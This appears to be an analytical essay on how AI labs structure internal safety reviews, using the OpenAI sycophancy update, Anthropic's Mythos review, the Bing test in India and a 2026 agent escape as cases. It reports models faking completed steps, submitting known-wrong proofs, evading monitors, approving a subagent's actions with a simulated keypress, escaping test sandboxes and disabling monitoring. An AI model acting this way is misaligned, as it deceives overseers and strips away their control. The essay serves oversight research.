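The table describes the arrangements in force at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in autumn 2026, as far as the companies have published them. The entries for Microsoft, Meta and xAI are based on their 2025 frameworks, and "not stated" means only that the framework does not cover the point. "Not public" means the company has not disclosed the point in the documents discussed here.

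| Check | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft (2025) | Meta (2025) | xAI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Advisers report to the chief executive or his designee, and a board committee oversees them | The board and trust receive internal comments after the executives decide | Internal councils review risks, but their line to the board is not public | Staff report to executive officers, with board oversight of the framework | Reviewers report to an unnamed leadership team | Each risk has an owner, but no oversight body is named |
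| Appointment and removal | Leadership appoints the advisers | Not public | Not public | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pay and equity | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Access to evidence | Advisers receive reports and can request more tests | Internal reviewers have seen unredacted reports | The assurance group has its own results, but what the councils see is not public | Executives receive assessments from before and after safeguards | The wider review group takes part only as needed | Not stated |
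| Authorship of the tests | Staff choose the tests, and advisers approve the threat models | Who designs the tests is not public | A group outside the model team runs assurance evaluations with held-back prompts | Staff run the tests, with outside experts where appropriate | Not stated | Not stated |
| Power after an objection | Advisers can only advise | The officer decides jointly with the chief executive, and a veto is uncertain | The Launch Review forum approves releases, but whether executives can overrule it is not public | Staff recommend and executives decide | The leadership team decides | Not stated |
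| Disclosure of dissent | Employees can request a summary of the advice | The board and trust receive comments, and some reviews are public | Not public | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

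## What can a non-binding first stage achieve?

At OpenAI and Microsoft, reviewers make recommendations to executives, who make the decision. The reviewers' assessments are non-binding because the executives are free to reject them. In a review with several stages, the first-stage assessment is the earliest formal judgement, and a company has sensible reasons to make it advisory.

Suppose a small team spends a day testing Heron, a model still in training. The team reports that the model sometimes claims to have run checks it never ran, and recommends keeping it away from the company's code until engineers know why. The head of research can accept or override this recommendation. Three months later, other reviewers examine the full evidence at the final gate before release.

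### Why make it advisory?

The main attraction of a non-binding first stage is that reviewers can raise problems early. If they find a problem during training, engineers can change the training tasks and carry on, but two days before launch the engineers may have to retrain the model and repeat weeks of tests. Reviewers can give advice early because it doesn't have to be complete, whereas a reviewer who wants to stop a model on her own authority needs evidence that will survive a challenge from the people who built it.

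An early check can also take little work. Anthropic spent many hundreds of hours of expert time on its full alignment assessment of Mythos Preview, and no company would want to repeat that for every snapshot. A rough one-day check can at least find the worst problems before staff start using the model.

People may also be more candid when a review is only advisory. A reviewer with a veto may hesitate to mention a vague worry because her colleagues will hear it as a threat to the launch, and engineers may be slow to share unfinished work with her. If she can only advise, she can say that something seems odd without defending a decision to stop the release.

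Early evidence is often weak, so a company that blocked a model whenever someone felt uneasy would often do so needlessly. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, weird models are common during development, and testers can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad. An advisory stage lets the company record a tester's impression and look for better evidence without stopping work.

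### Formal and real authority

All these benefits depend on someone acting on the advice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), an economics paper, can help explain when that happens. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In this theory, real authority depends on who has the information.

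The head of research has formal authority over Heron. But if she hasn't studied the evidence and trusts the reviewers to want roughly what she wants, she will usually do better by following their recommendation than by guessing. When she follows it, the reviewers effectively make the decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, like the expert committees that advise drug regulators, has no formal authority over the final decision but could have considerable real authority. Conversely, a reviewer with a formal veto may have little real authority if she sees only the developers' summary.

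According to Aghion and Tirole, a subordinate has more real authority when the superior is overloaded, when the decision is urgent, or when the subordinate has more than one superior. For example, a head of research with six models to consider has little time to second-guess a recommendation on any of them, and a reviewer who also answers to the board is harder to ignore.

Urgency doesn't necessarily help the safety reviewers, however, because other subordinates have information too. The product team may have test results showing that customers love Heron. If the head of research has an hour to decide, she may follow the team with the clearest numbers, and early safety evidence seldom comes in clear numbers.

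Giving subordinates more real authority encourages them to take the initiative, but their superior loses some control. An override therefore also affects later reviews. The head of research regains control of one decision, but if she rejects nine warnings out of ten, her reviewers have little reason to spend a weekend tracing the next strange result. Their advice may get worse without her noticing, and she may then feel justified in having ignored them.

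### How advice fails

A stage is made advisory because some of its warnings will be wrong, so overriding it is a failure only when the warning was correct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports such failures in the training of the company's own models. A training environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the results, and a faulty one can reward a model for cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and people decided what to do about each flag. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

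Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, though it doesn't attribute these dismissals to workload. To see what such flaws could do, it trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get a better score. Anthropic suspects that flaws of this kind contributed to real incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to computer systems, even though some of the individual flags may have looked minor.

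A fixed launch date makes a wrong override more likely. Suppose a warning about Heron has a 40% chance of being right, and a bad launch would cost the company $50 million. Ignoring the warning then carries an expected loss of $20 million, so a delay that costs $10 million is worth it. But if the company has already announced the date, booked the event and promised customers access, the same delay might cost $30 million, making it cheaper to launch even though Heron is no safer. If much of the harm would fall on people outside the company, a company that counts only its own losses will favour launching even more strongly.

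An early clearance can also do damage. Reviewers at the final gate have limited time, and if they know that a capable team has already cleared Heron, they may concentrate on other things. That is sensible if the team tested for the fault in question, but it may have had only a day and tested for something else. The final reviewers may not know what the team left out, perhaps because they see its conclusion only as a line in a summary.

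### A worked example

Suppose a company develops 100 models, 10 of which pose unacceptable risks. If a final gate catches 70% of those 10, the company releases the other three.

The company then adds a first stage that flags six of the 10. Leaders act on half of these warnings and stop three models, which leaves seven for the final gate. If the two stages err independently, so that a fault missed by one is no harder for the other to find, the gate still catches 70% of the seven and the company releases the other 30%, or 2.1. If the first stage were binding, it would stop all six flagged models, and the company would release 30% of the remaining four, or 1.2.

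It is generous to assume that the two stages miss faults independently, because some faults are more obvious than others and both stages may use similar tests. Suppose instead that the final gate catches 90% of the models that the first stage flags but only 40% of those it doesn't. If all 10 models reached it, the gate would still catch seven (90% of six plus 40% of four). But the first stage is now mostly finding models that the gate would have caught anyway. Three flagged models reach the gate because leaders ignored the warnings, and on average 0.3 of these get through. On average, 2.4 of the four unflagged models also get through, for a total of 2.7. Making the first stage binding would reduce the total only to 2.4.

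Finally, suppose that the early clearance makes the final reviewers less careful, so that they catch 30% of the unflagged models instead of 40%. The company then releases 2.8 of the four unflagged models and 0.3 of the flagged ones. The total, 3.1, is worse than with no first stage.

| Situation | Unacceptable models released if leaders heed half the warnings | Unacceptable models released if the first stage is binding |
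|---|---|---|
| The stages err independently | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Both stages tend to miss the same faults | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Both tend to miss the same faults, and clearance makes the final reviewers less careful | 3.1 | 2.8 |

Without a first stage, the figure is 3. In the last situation, leaders would have to heed two-thirds of the warnings just to get back to 3.

False alarms delay acceptable models. Suppose the first stage also flags nine of the 90 acceptable models, so that six of its 15 warnings are right. If leaders heed half the warnings without being able to tell the good from the bad, they hold up 4.5 acceptable models on average, whereas a binding stage would hold up all nine. When the stages err independently, the company holds up five acceptable models for every unacceptable release it prevents, whether the first stage is advisory or binding. When both stages tend to miss the same faults,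 it holds up 15. If each holdup lasts two weeks, preventing one unacceptable release takes 10 weeks of delay in the first case and 30 in the second. If clearance also makes the final reviewers less careful, an advisory stage can cause these delays and still leave the company releasing more unacceptable models than it did without the stage.

The best argument for an advisory stage over a binding one is that good leaders can tell correct warnings from false ones better than chance. Suppose they heed five of the six correct warnings but only two of the nine false ones. If the stages err independently, the company releases an average of 1.5 unacceptable models, slightly more than the 1.2 under a binding stage, but it holds up two acceptable models instead of nine. Many companies would reasonably prefer that. But leaders who are keen to launch may dismiss correct warnings as easily as false ones.

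In the example, only releases count and every unacceptable model is equally bad. A first stage can also prevent harm inside the company before a model reaches the final gate, which is useful even if the gate would have caught the model later. Leaders who heed a warning rarely abandon the model. Engineers usually try to fix it, so the warning's value depends largely on whether they fix the underlying fault or only the behaviour the reviewers noticed.

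### OpenAI's sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, even though some of its own testers were uneasy. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update got through the company's review.

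OpenAI ran several kinds of checks, but only some could block a launch. Its safety evaluations could block one, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. It used its tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) more to track progress than to block a launch. Experienced staff also spent a lot of time talking to each new model, which the company called "vibe checks". The staff could raise concerns, but OpenAI did not yet treat a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

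None of the checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the release process did not include their work. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on tests. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. The other behavioural tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

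OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' impressions alone but decided to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

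The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' vibe checks. The testers turned out to be more accurate than the measurements, but their warning was hard to act on because they did not identify a fault, a likely victim or a test that would settle the question. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the testers had no formal authority, and their information was too vague to give them much real authority against favourable measurements.

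The measurements also had a weakness, because they partly tracked the same user approval that the training rewarded. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests also counted such ratings, along with users' preferences and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to please users would naturally do well in the tests.

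The A/B test was therefore likely to miss the fault that the training had introduced, much as the final gate in the numerical example misses what the first stage missed. The testers' unease was valuable because it came from a different kind of evidence, their own sense of how the model should behave.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and, in some cases, let users volunteer to try a model before launch. These changes give hands-on testers' concerns more weight. But OpenAI did not say who would decide whether those concerns were strong enough to block a launch, so an executive who preferred the A/B results might still be able to overrule the testers.

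### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic's 24-hour check on Mythos Preview had more power than OpenAI's vibe checks, because wider internal use of the model as an agent could not begin until the check ended. After that, the testers could only advise research leadership.

The testers recommended going ahead, so the review did not reveal how leadership would have responded to an objection. They found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. It refused to steal its weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, even under pressure. In one test it received malicious instructions and told the user about them instead of following them.

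They also found several worrying tendencies. The model was better than its predecessor at carrying out a hidden task without alerting a monitor. It sometimes invented steps it had not completed, and in difficult mathematics it sometimes knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. Anthropic reports that these themes recurred throughout its later assessment, so the review was useful as an early account of what to watch for, regardless of its verdict.

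The first stage missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged once staff used the model more widely. In one case, an earlier version of Mythos Preview could not start a second agent with permission checks turned off. It started one with the checks on, then wrote a script that simulated a keypress to approve any action the second agent attempted.

Anthropic's explanation is that the review did not test the model hard enough on long autonomous tasks. The automated tester struggled to fake very long records of work convincingly. Limiting access to a small group made the review safer but exposed the model to fewer kinds of situations than ordinary use would. With only 24 hours, the team concentrated on the most blatant failures.

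A short review can reveal that a model often behaves badly, but it can reveal little about very rare behaviour, however serious the consequences. When Anthropic monitored internal use of the model, it found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, or one in 10,000. A tester would need about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing even one event that rare, assuming the test resembles real use. Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of responses, so a tester would need about 1.5 million to have the same chance of seeing it.

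There is no sign that the clearance made Anthropic stop looking for problems. It kept monitoring the model, found the incidents and changed the training several times in response. The clearance did, however, give many more people access to a flawed version. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that staff used the early versions extensively and that the company shared them with some outside pilot users. Under its previous practice, staff would have had that access without any such review, so the review probably did no harm by comparison. But it would have been a mistake to treat the clearance as evidence that the model was safe for long unsupervised tasks.

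The later monitoring succeeded because it used different evidence from the review. In a separate exercise, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to put bugs into code only once it had worked in several sessions with the same memory file. The company's monitoring detected the harmful behaviour but its alignment audit did not, even though audits had detected the planted problems in three earlier exercises. A second check is much more useful if it can detect problems that the first cannot, but monitoring finds a fault only after the model has begun to act on it.

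Anthropic thought the 24-hour review was worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models, with practice runs on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the tools that staff use. The contents page of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lists no section on such a review, although the company may have done one without giving it a section.

### Making advice harder to ignore

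The simplest remedy is to require written reasons for an override. If the head of research wanted to let Heron into the company's code against the team's advice, she would have to explain in writing why the team's finding does not justify a delay. The explanation should answer the team's objection and state what would show the decision to be wrong, because anyone can write "we consider the risk acceptable". In the sycophancy case, an executive would have had to explain why users' satisfaction answered the concerns of testers who thought the model was behaving strangely. That might have exposed the weakness in the A/B test before the launch.

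Reviewers would have to write down what worries them and which test might settle it. Bowman and colleagues published a critical internal review alongside their report on sabotage, so a written disagreement need not stop a company from reaching a decision. The same discipline can apply to small decisions, such as whether to dismiss a flag on a training environment. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for those dismissals, and during an overhaul in April 2026 it required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before returning to training.

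Written reasons work less well when the person who writes them is also the one who reads them. Automatic escalation sends a disputed decision to someone else under a rule the company sets in advance. For example, if the reviewers still object after reading the head of research's reply, the case could go to a board committee, and Heron would stay where it was for up to five working days while the committee considered the case. The reviewers would still have no veto, but they could cause a short delay, and the executive could not keep the disagreement private.

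In the numerical example, leaders reject half of the 15 warnings, so at most seven or eight cases in every 100 models would reach the committee. Three of them would involve models that really were unacceptable. A committee could manage that number, but it would be overloaded if reviewers escalated every small doubt. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, it would then tend to approve whatever its best-informed subordinates proposed. Escalation may also make reviewers more guarded, because a formal objection would have larger consequences. A company could preserve some candour by letting reviewers raise doubts informally and escalating only the objections they choose to sign.

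Neither remedy helps with a fault that the first stage did not notice, since there is no warning to override. To catch such a fault, the final gate needs reviewers who don't rely on the early clearance. One way is to have them examine Heron and write down their own judgement before they learn what the first team concluded. In the worst version of the numerical example, where the company releases 3.1 unacceptable models, persuading leaders to heed every warning would lower that to 2.8. Stopping the final reviewers from relying on the clearance would lower it to 2.7, even if leaders still ignored half the warnings.

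The company would have to hide warnings as well as clearances from the final reviewers, because reviewers who normally hear about warnings will take silence to mean that the model passed. But hiding a specific warning, such as the one about Heron's invented checks, deprives them of information about where to look. They should therefore receive it as soon as they have recorded their first judgement, with time to run more tests before giving a final one. The company should immediately report an urgent danger to whoever can contain it, whatever the rules on blindness.

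Blind review is also of little use if both stages depend on the same evidence. The users in OpenAI's A/B test presumably didn't know about the testers' unease, but they still approved of the model because they judged it by much the same standard that had shaped its training. The final reviewers need some tests of their own. In Google DeepMind's assurance evaluations, for example, a separate group keeps its prompts from the developers. For Heron, if the first team spent a day on short tasks, the final reviewers should spend most of their time on long ones.

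## When have reviews been skipped, rushed or too narrow?

OpenAI's sycophantic update went through the checks the company had at the time, but none of them measured sycophancy. In other cases, critics have accused a company of skipping a review, rushing it, or holding it at the wrong time. Most of the well-known cases involve OpenAI, partly because its former staff have talked to reporters and its executives have testified under oath in a lawsuit.

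### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve any use of OpenAI's most capable models before they reached the public. In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Some of the results came from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

In *Items tagged bing*, Willison (2023) pointed to a complaint that a user in India posted on a Microsoft forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. The user described a rude new chat mode in Bing, which had produced the line "I am perfect and superior." The post doesn't prove which model was responsible, but Willison recognised the same misbehaviour that other Bing users were reporting in February 2023.

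Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made the story of Microsoft's Bing test in India public. He told the New York Times that the companies' safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down, and gave the test as his example. According to Roose (2024), he had heard that Microsoft went ahead without approval. He also said that the safety board learned of the test from reports of Bing's strange behaviour and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

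Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first denied this, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* then warned readers not to expect dramatic revelations, since the allegation was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and Microsoft had denied it. After the article appeared, Microsoft changed its account. Shaw said that "after more research" the company had found that Bing did run a small trial using an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later.

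Microsoft's admission settles the main fact, but OpenAI's part in the episode is less certain. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI reported that the company advised against the test. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers before Bing's chatbot launched. If both reports are right, OpenAI could only advise its partner, even though the joint board formally gave it a veto.

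OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. In the New Yorker article that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, an employee took director Tasha McCauley aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that it "just was kind of completely ignored".

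In May 2026 a federal court in California heard a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a team preparing OpenAI for more powerful AI, testified about the Indian test. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk, but she thought the company needed strong precedents so that people would reliably follow the process when models became more dangerous.

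The harm was apparently slight, but the skipped review still seems to matter, because a veto over launches is useful only if launches reach the people who hold it, and the safety board depended on Microsoft to submit this one. The only consequence Microsoft described was approval after the fact. TechCrunch reports that the incident was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, after staff and Microsoft backed him, and the directors who had opposed him stepped down.

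### A claim that no review was needed

A company can also avoid a review by deciding that the rule doesn't apply. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, described an apparent attempt to do this in a video deposition heard in court on 6 May 2026. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), she said Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new GPT model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board.

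When a lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

By Murati's account, the review did take place. According to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the stronger claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. If he and Murati meant the same model, they cannot both be right about whether it was reviewed. Murati's account deserves more weight because she was under oath and describing her own actions, whereas Molo was arguing a case.

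McCauley, a former director, testified that the directors did not trust the information they were receiving enough to make informed decisions. Helen Toner, another former director, had said on a podcast in 2024 that OpenAI executives gave the board evidence of Altman lying and being manipulative. Their statements make Murati's account more plausible, but neither confirms what Altman told her about the legal department.

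Some of these witnesses had interests of their own. Murati now runs a rival AI company. Musk also owned one, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that he could benefit if the case hindered OpenAI. But Murati wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, pressed the directors who dismissed him to justify their decision more fully, and said her criticism of him was entirely about management.

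Altman has defended himself in more general terms. When The Verge asked why the board had lost trust in him, he said the directors could better answer that. In court, Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Murati, Toner and others to attack Altman's credibility. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. That may be true, but it does not address Murati's testimony.

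OpenAI has since clarified its rules, and the Safety Advisory Group now decides unclear cases. A chief executive who claimed an exemption would therefore be contradicting a written procedure, although he could still launch without the group's advice. Murati was senior enough to question the chief executive's account and take it to the company's top lawyer, but a junior reviewer who heard that the lawyers had approved an exemption might have believed it.

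### Nine days for GPT-4o

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new versions of its technology for safety. In May 2024 it said that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed reports on a model's capabilities and made recommendations before deployment. The American legislators Warren and Trahan cited this statement in a letter to Altman. Neither the promise nor the statement included a minimum time for testing.

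OpenAI launched GPT-4o that same month. Three people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol meant to prevent catastrophic harm, because OpenAI's leaders had already set a launch date. They spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. According to the account in the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited employees to a party for the new model before testing had begun. Fortune (2024) later reported, also citing unnamed sources, that staff had nine days to test the model.

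OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety, although another of its representatives acknowledged that the review timetable had been compressed. Both statements could be true if staff completed every planned test, but staff also need time to act on what they find. If a test on the seventh day had revealed a serious fault, engineers would have had two days to understand it, fix it and retest the model. Otherwise, someone would have had to ask for a delay after the invitations had gone out.

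None of these accounts identifies a catastrophic danger that the tests missed. GPT-4o became sycophantic after an update almost a year later, so its sycophancy is weak evidence about the quality of the original tests. The stronger criticism is that leaders chose the release date before they had the safety evidence.

By that September, the board's Safety and Security Committee had the authority to delay a release. The committee gave safety staff somewhere to take an objection but did not guarantee them more time. In October, Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left the company and said it was disbanding the team and moving its staff to other groups.

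### From months to days

At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, OpenAI committed to testing its frontier models before release and publishing the results. OpenAI could keep that commitment with tests of almost any length. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days.

Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, asked OpenAI about the report. A spokesperson replied that "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that describing the testing as reduced was not very fair. The spokesperson also referred the newsletter to the second version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published that day, but did not say how long testing now took.

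Shorter testing is not always worse. The new framework relies heavily on automated tests, which can run thousands of tasks in a day that would once have taken experts weeks. Uplift trials and red-teaming are harder to speed up, because trial participants need time to attempt the task and red-teamers need time to notice and explore unexpected weaknesses. The change from months to days is therefore worrying mainly if OpenAI dropped these slower tests, and the company's answer did not make clear whether it had.

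There is some evidence that OpenAI reduced one kind of demanding test. The company had promised to test versions of its models that had received extra training to perform better in risky areas such as bioengineering. These versions give testers a better idea of what a determined person might get from the model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "overall happy" that OpenAI had updated its framework, but criticised the company for quietly abandoning this promise.

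OpenAI also used its own definitions to limit what it had to report. The day before the new framework appeared, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. Earlier that year it had released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing a report that did describe it as a frontier model, which was too late to inform early users.

Employees also found this hard to follow. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised". If employees could not tell whether a review had met its own rules, they could hardly have reported a breach. The new framework described more fully who reviews a model and who decides, but it set no minimum testing time, so OpenAI could follow every step and still test a model very quickly. The framework therefore did not resolve the dispute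 over the Financial Times report.

### An attack during testing

Until late 2026, OpenAI's published rules mainly covered deployment. When the main decision comes after the tests, people can easily assume that testing itself is safe.

In July 2026 the test itself was dangerous, because experimental OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and has since published technical and independent reports, so the basic facts are much better established than those of GPT-4o's launch tests.

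Stricter review at public release could not have prevented the attack, because the harm happened before the models reached that stage. Even OpenAI's critics still mistake the incident for a public release. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announced a joint demand by 15 states, describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July, but the models had escaped from a test.

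To prevent such an attack, somebody would have had to review the test before it started. Suppose Heron's developers want to test how well it can attack computer systems. A reviewer would need to ask whether Heron could escape the test environment, who would notice, and how quickly they could stop it. These questions are awkward for a policy based on thresholds, because the company runs the test to find out how capable Heron is. The reviewer would have to assume that Heron might be more capable than anyone has yet shown.

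OpenAI had not done this, and its chief scientist, Pachocki, admitted that the company was not monitoring the model. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents could now get round technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody had directed. The attack is an important warning about the technology, but it is also a reason to ask why OpenAI was not monitoring the model.

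Other incidents happened at similar stages. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and that agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. The state also says OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Because a review at public release would have been too late, the review needed to come before internal deployment, when it could at least have checked whether the agents could interfere with the systems that supervised them.

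OpenAI paused some of its work after these incidents and promised more isolated test environments, stronger controls on agents and more resources for intervening when a model misbehaves. ITPro reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR's examination and the company's newer internal reviews and safety cases move scrutiny to the earlier stage where these failures occurred.

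OpenAI's public reporting may not have kept up with its change of approach. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog. The group claimed OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. This is an advocacy group's claim, not a regulator's finding. If the claim is right, the public had no assessment of the kind of danger the July attack had just demonstrated.

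### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting agents into other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

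According to the Los Angeles Times, California's main allegation about internal review is that OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous models in a test environment with exploitable weaknesses and too little supervision. Bonta calls the July attack entirely foreseeable and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) describes a 31-page filing in which the state also accuses the company of "deficient safety procedures". The reported allegations concern how OpenAI tested and supervised its models, and do not include a claim that an executive overrode the Safety Advisory Group to launch one.

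Whether the attack was foreseeable will probably be hard to settle. Pachocki's admission that OpenAI underestimated the model could help the company by suggesting that staff did not expect it to escape. It could also help the state, since a careful developer might have monitored an experimental model because it did not know what the model could do. Documents written before the test would be better evidence than anything either side has said since. If a reviewer had warned that the environment was weak, the state's case would be much stronger.

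According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but that many cases would be hard to explain as a single unlucky failure, and they raise the question of whether anyone responsible for approving further tests knew about the earlier ones.

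OpenAI denies that the problem is peculiar to its culture. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI company has identified. He said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously, has strengthened its safeguards since July and will keep working with the attorney general. Anthropic's admission that its own models gained unauthorised access to computer systems partly supports him, but similar failures at rival companies do not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

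California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations very differently, but court-ordered changes might well affect OpenAI's testing more than the penalties would.

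In 2025, California attorney general Rob Bonta helped clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring under a binding agreement, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. The agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta is therefore now challenging the results of a system he had partly relied on. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

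### How failures come to light

People took considerable risks to reveal some of these cases. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's standard agreement not to criticise the company after leaving, although he believed this could cost him equity worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said it had never taken back vested equity from former employees and would remove the clause. The people who described GPT-4o's tests did so anonymously. Murati's account of the safety board became public through sworn testimony in a lawsuit, more than a year after she had left OpenAI.

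Employees still fear the consequences of speaking up. In October 2026, OpenAI defended firing safety researchers, who said their treatment would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Even if the company had good grounds, the firings might have that effect. There have therefore probably been more cases than are publicly known, and nobody outside the companies can estimate how many.

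The cases that become public are also not a fair sample. People who leave a company unhappy have more reason to talk than those who were satisfied, and lawyers look for evidence that helps their side. When a reviewer finds a fault and persuades the engineers to fix it, a leak or lawsuit seldom follows. These cases therefore don't establish that OpenAI's reviews usually fail, or that they fail more often than those of a company whose former employees have said nothing. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's, though she called this speculative.

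Disclosure can distort the comparison further, because a company that searches its records thoroughly and reports what it finds may look worse than one that never searches. California's figure of more than 80 incidents comes from OpenAI's own reports. Regulators cannot ignore such reports, but if they treat a high count as proof of a bad safety culture, other companies will have a reason to search less carefully.

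A single case can still show how a review fails, and a company can fix that weakness without knowing how common it is. Microsoft's admission shows that a model could reach the public before a board with a veto had seen it. The attack on Hugging Face shows that a model can do serious harm while its developer is still testing it.

Leaks and lawsuits are least useful for failures that nobody inside the company has noticed. Microsoft corrected its initial denial about India only after more research, so the spokesman who gave it may have believed it. Anthropic took eleven months to realise that its filters against bioweapon requests were off for some of its contractors, and until then no employee could have leaked the problem and no lawyer would have known to ask about it.

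## When have reviews delayed or stopped a model?

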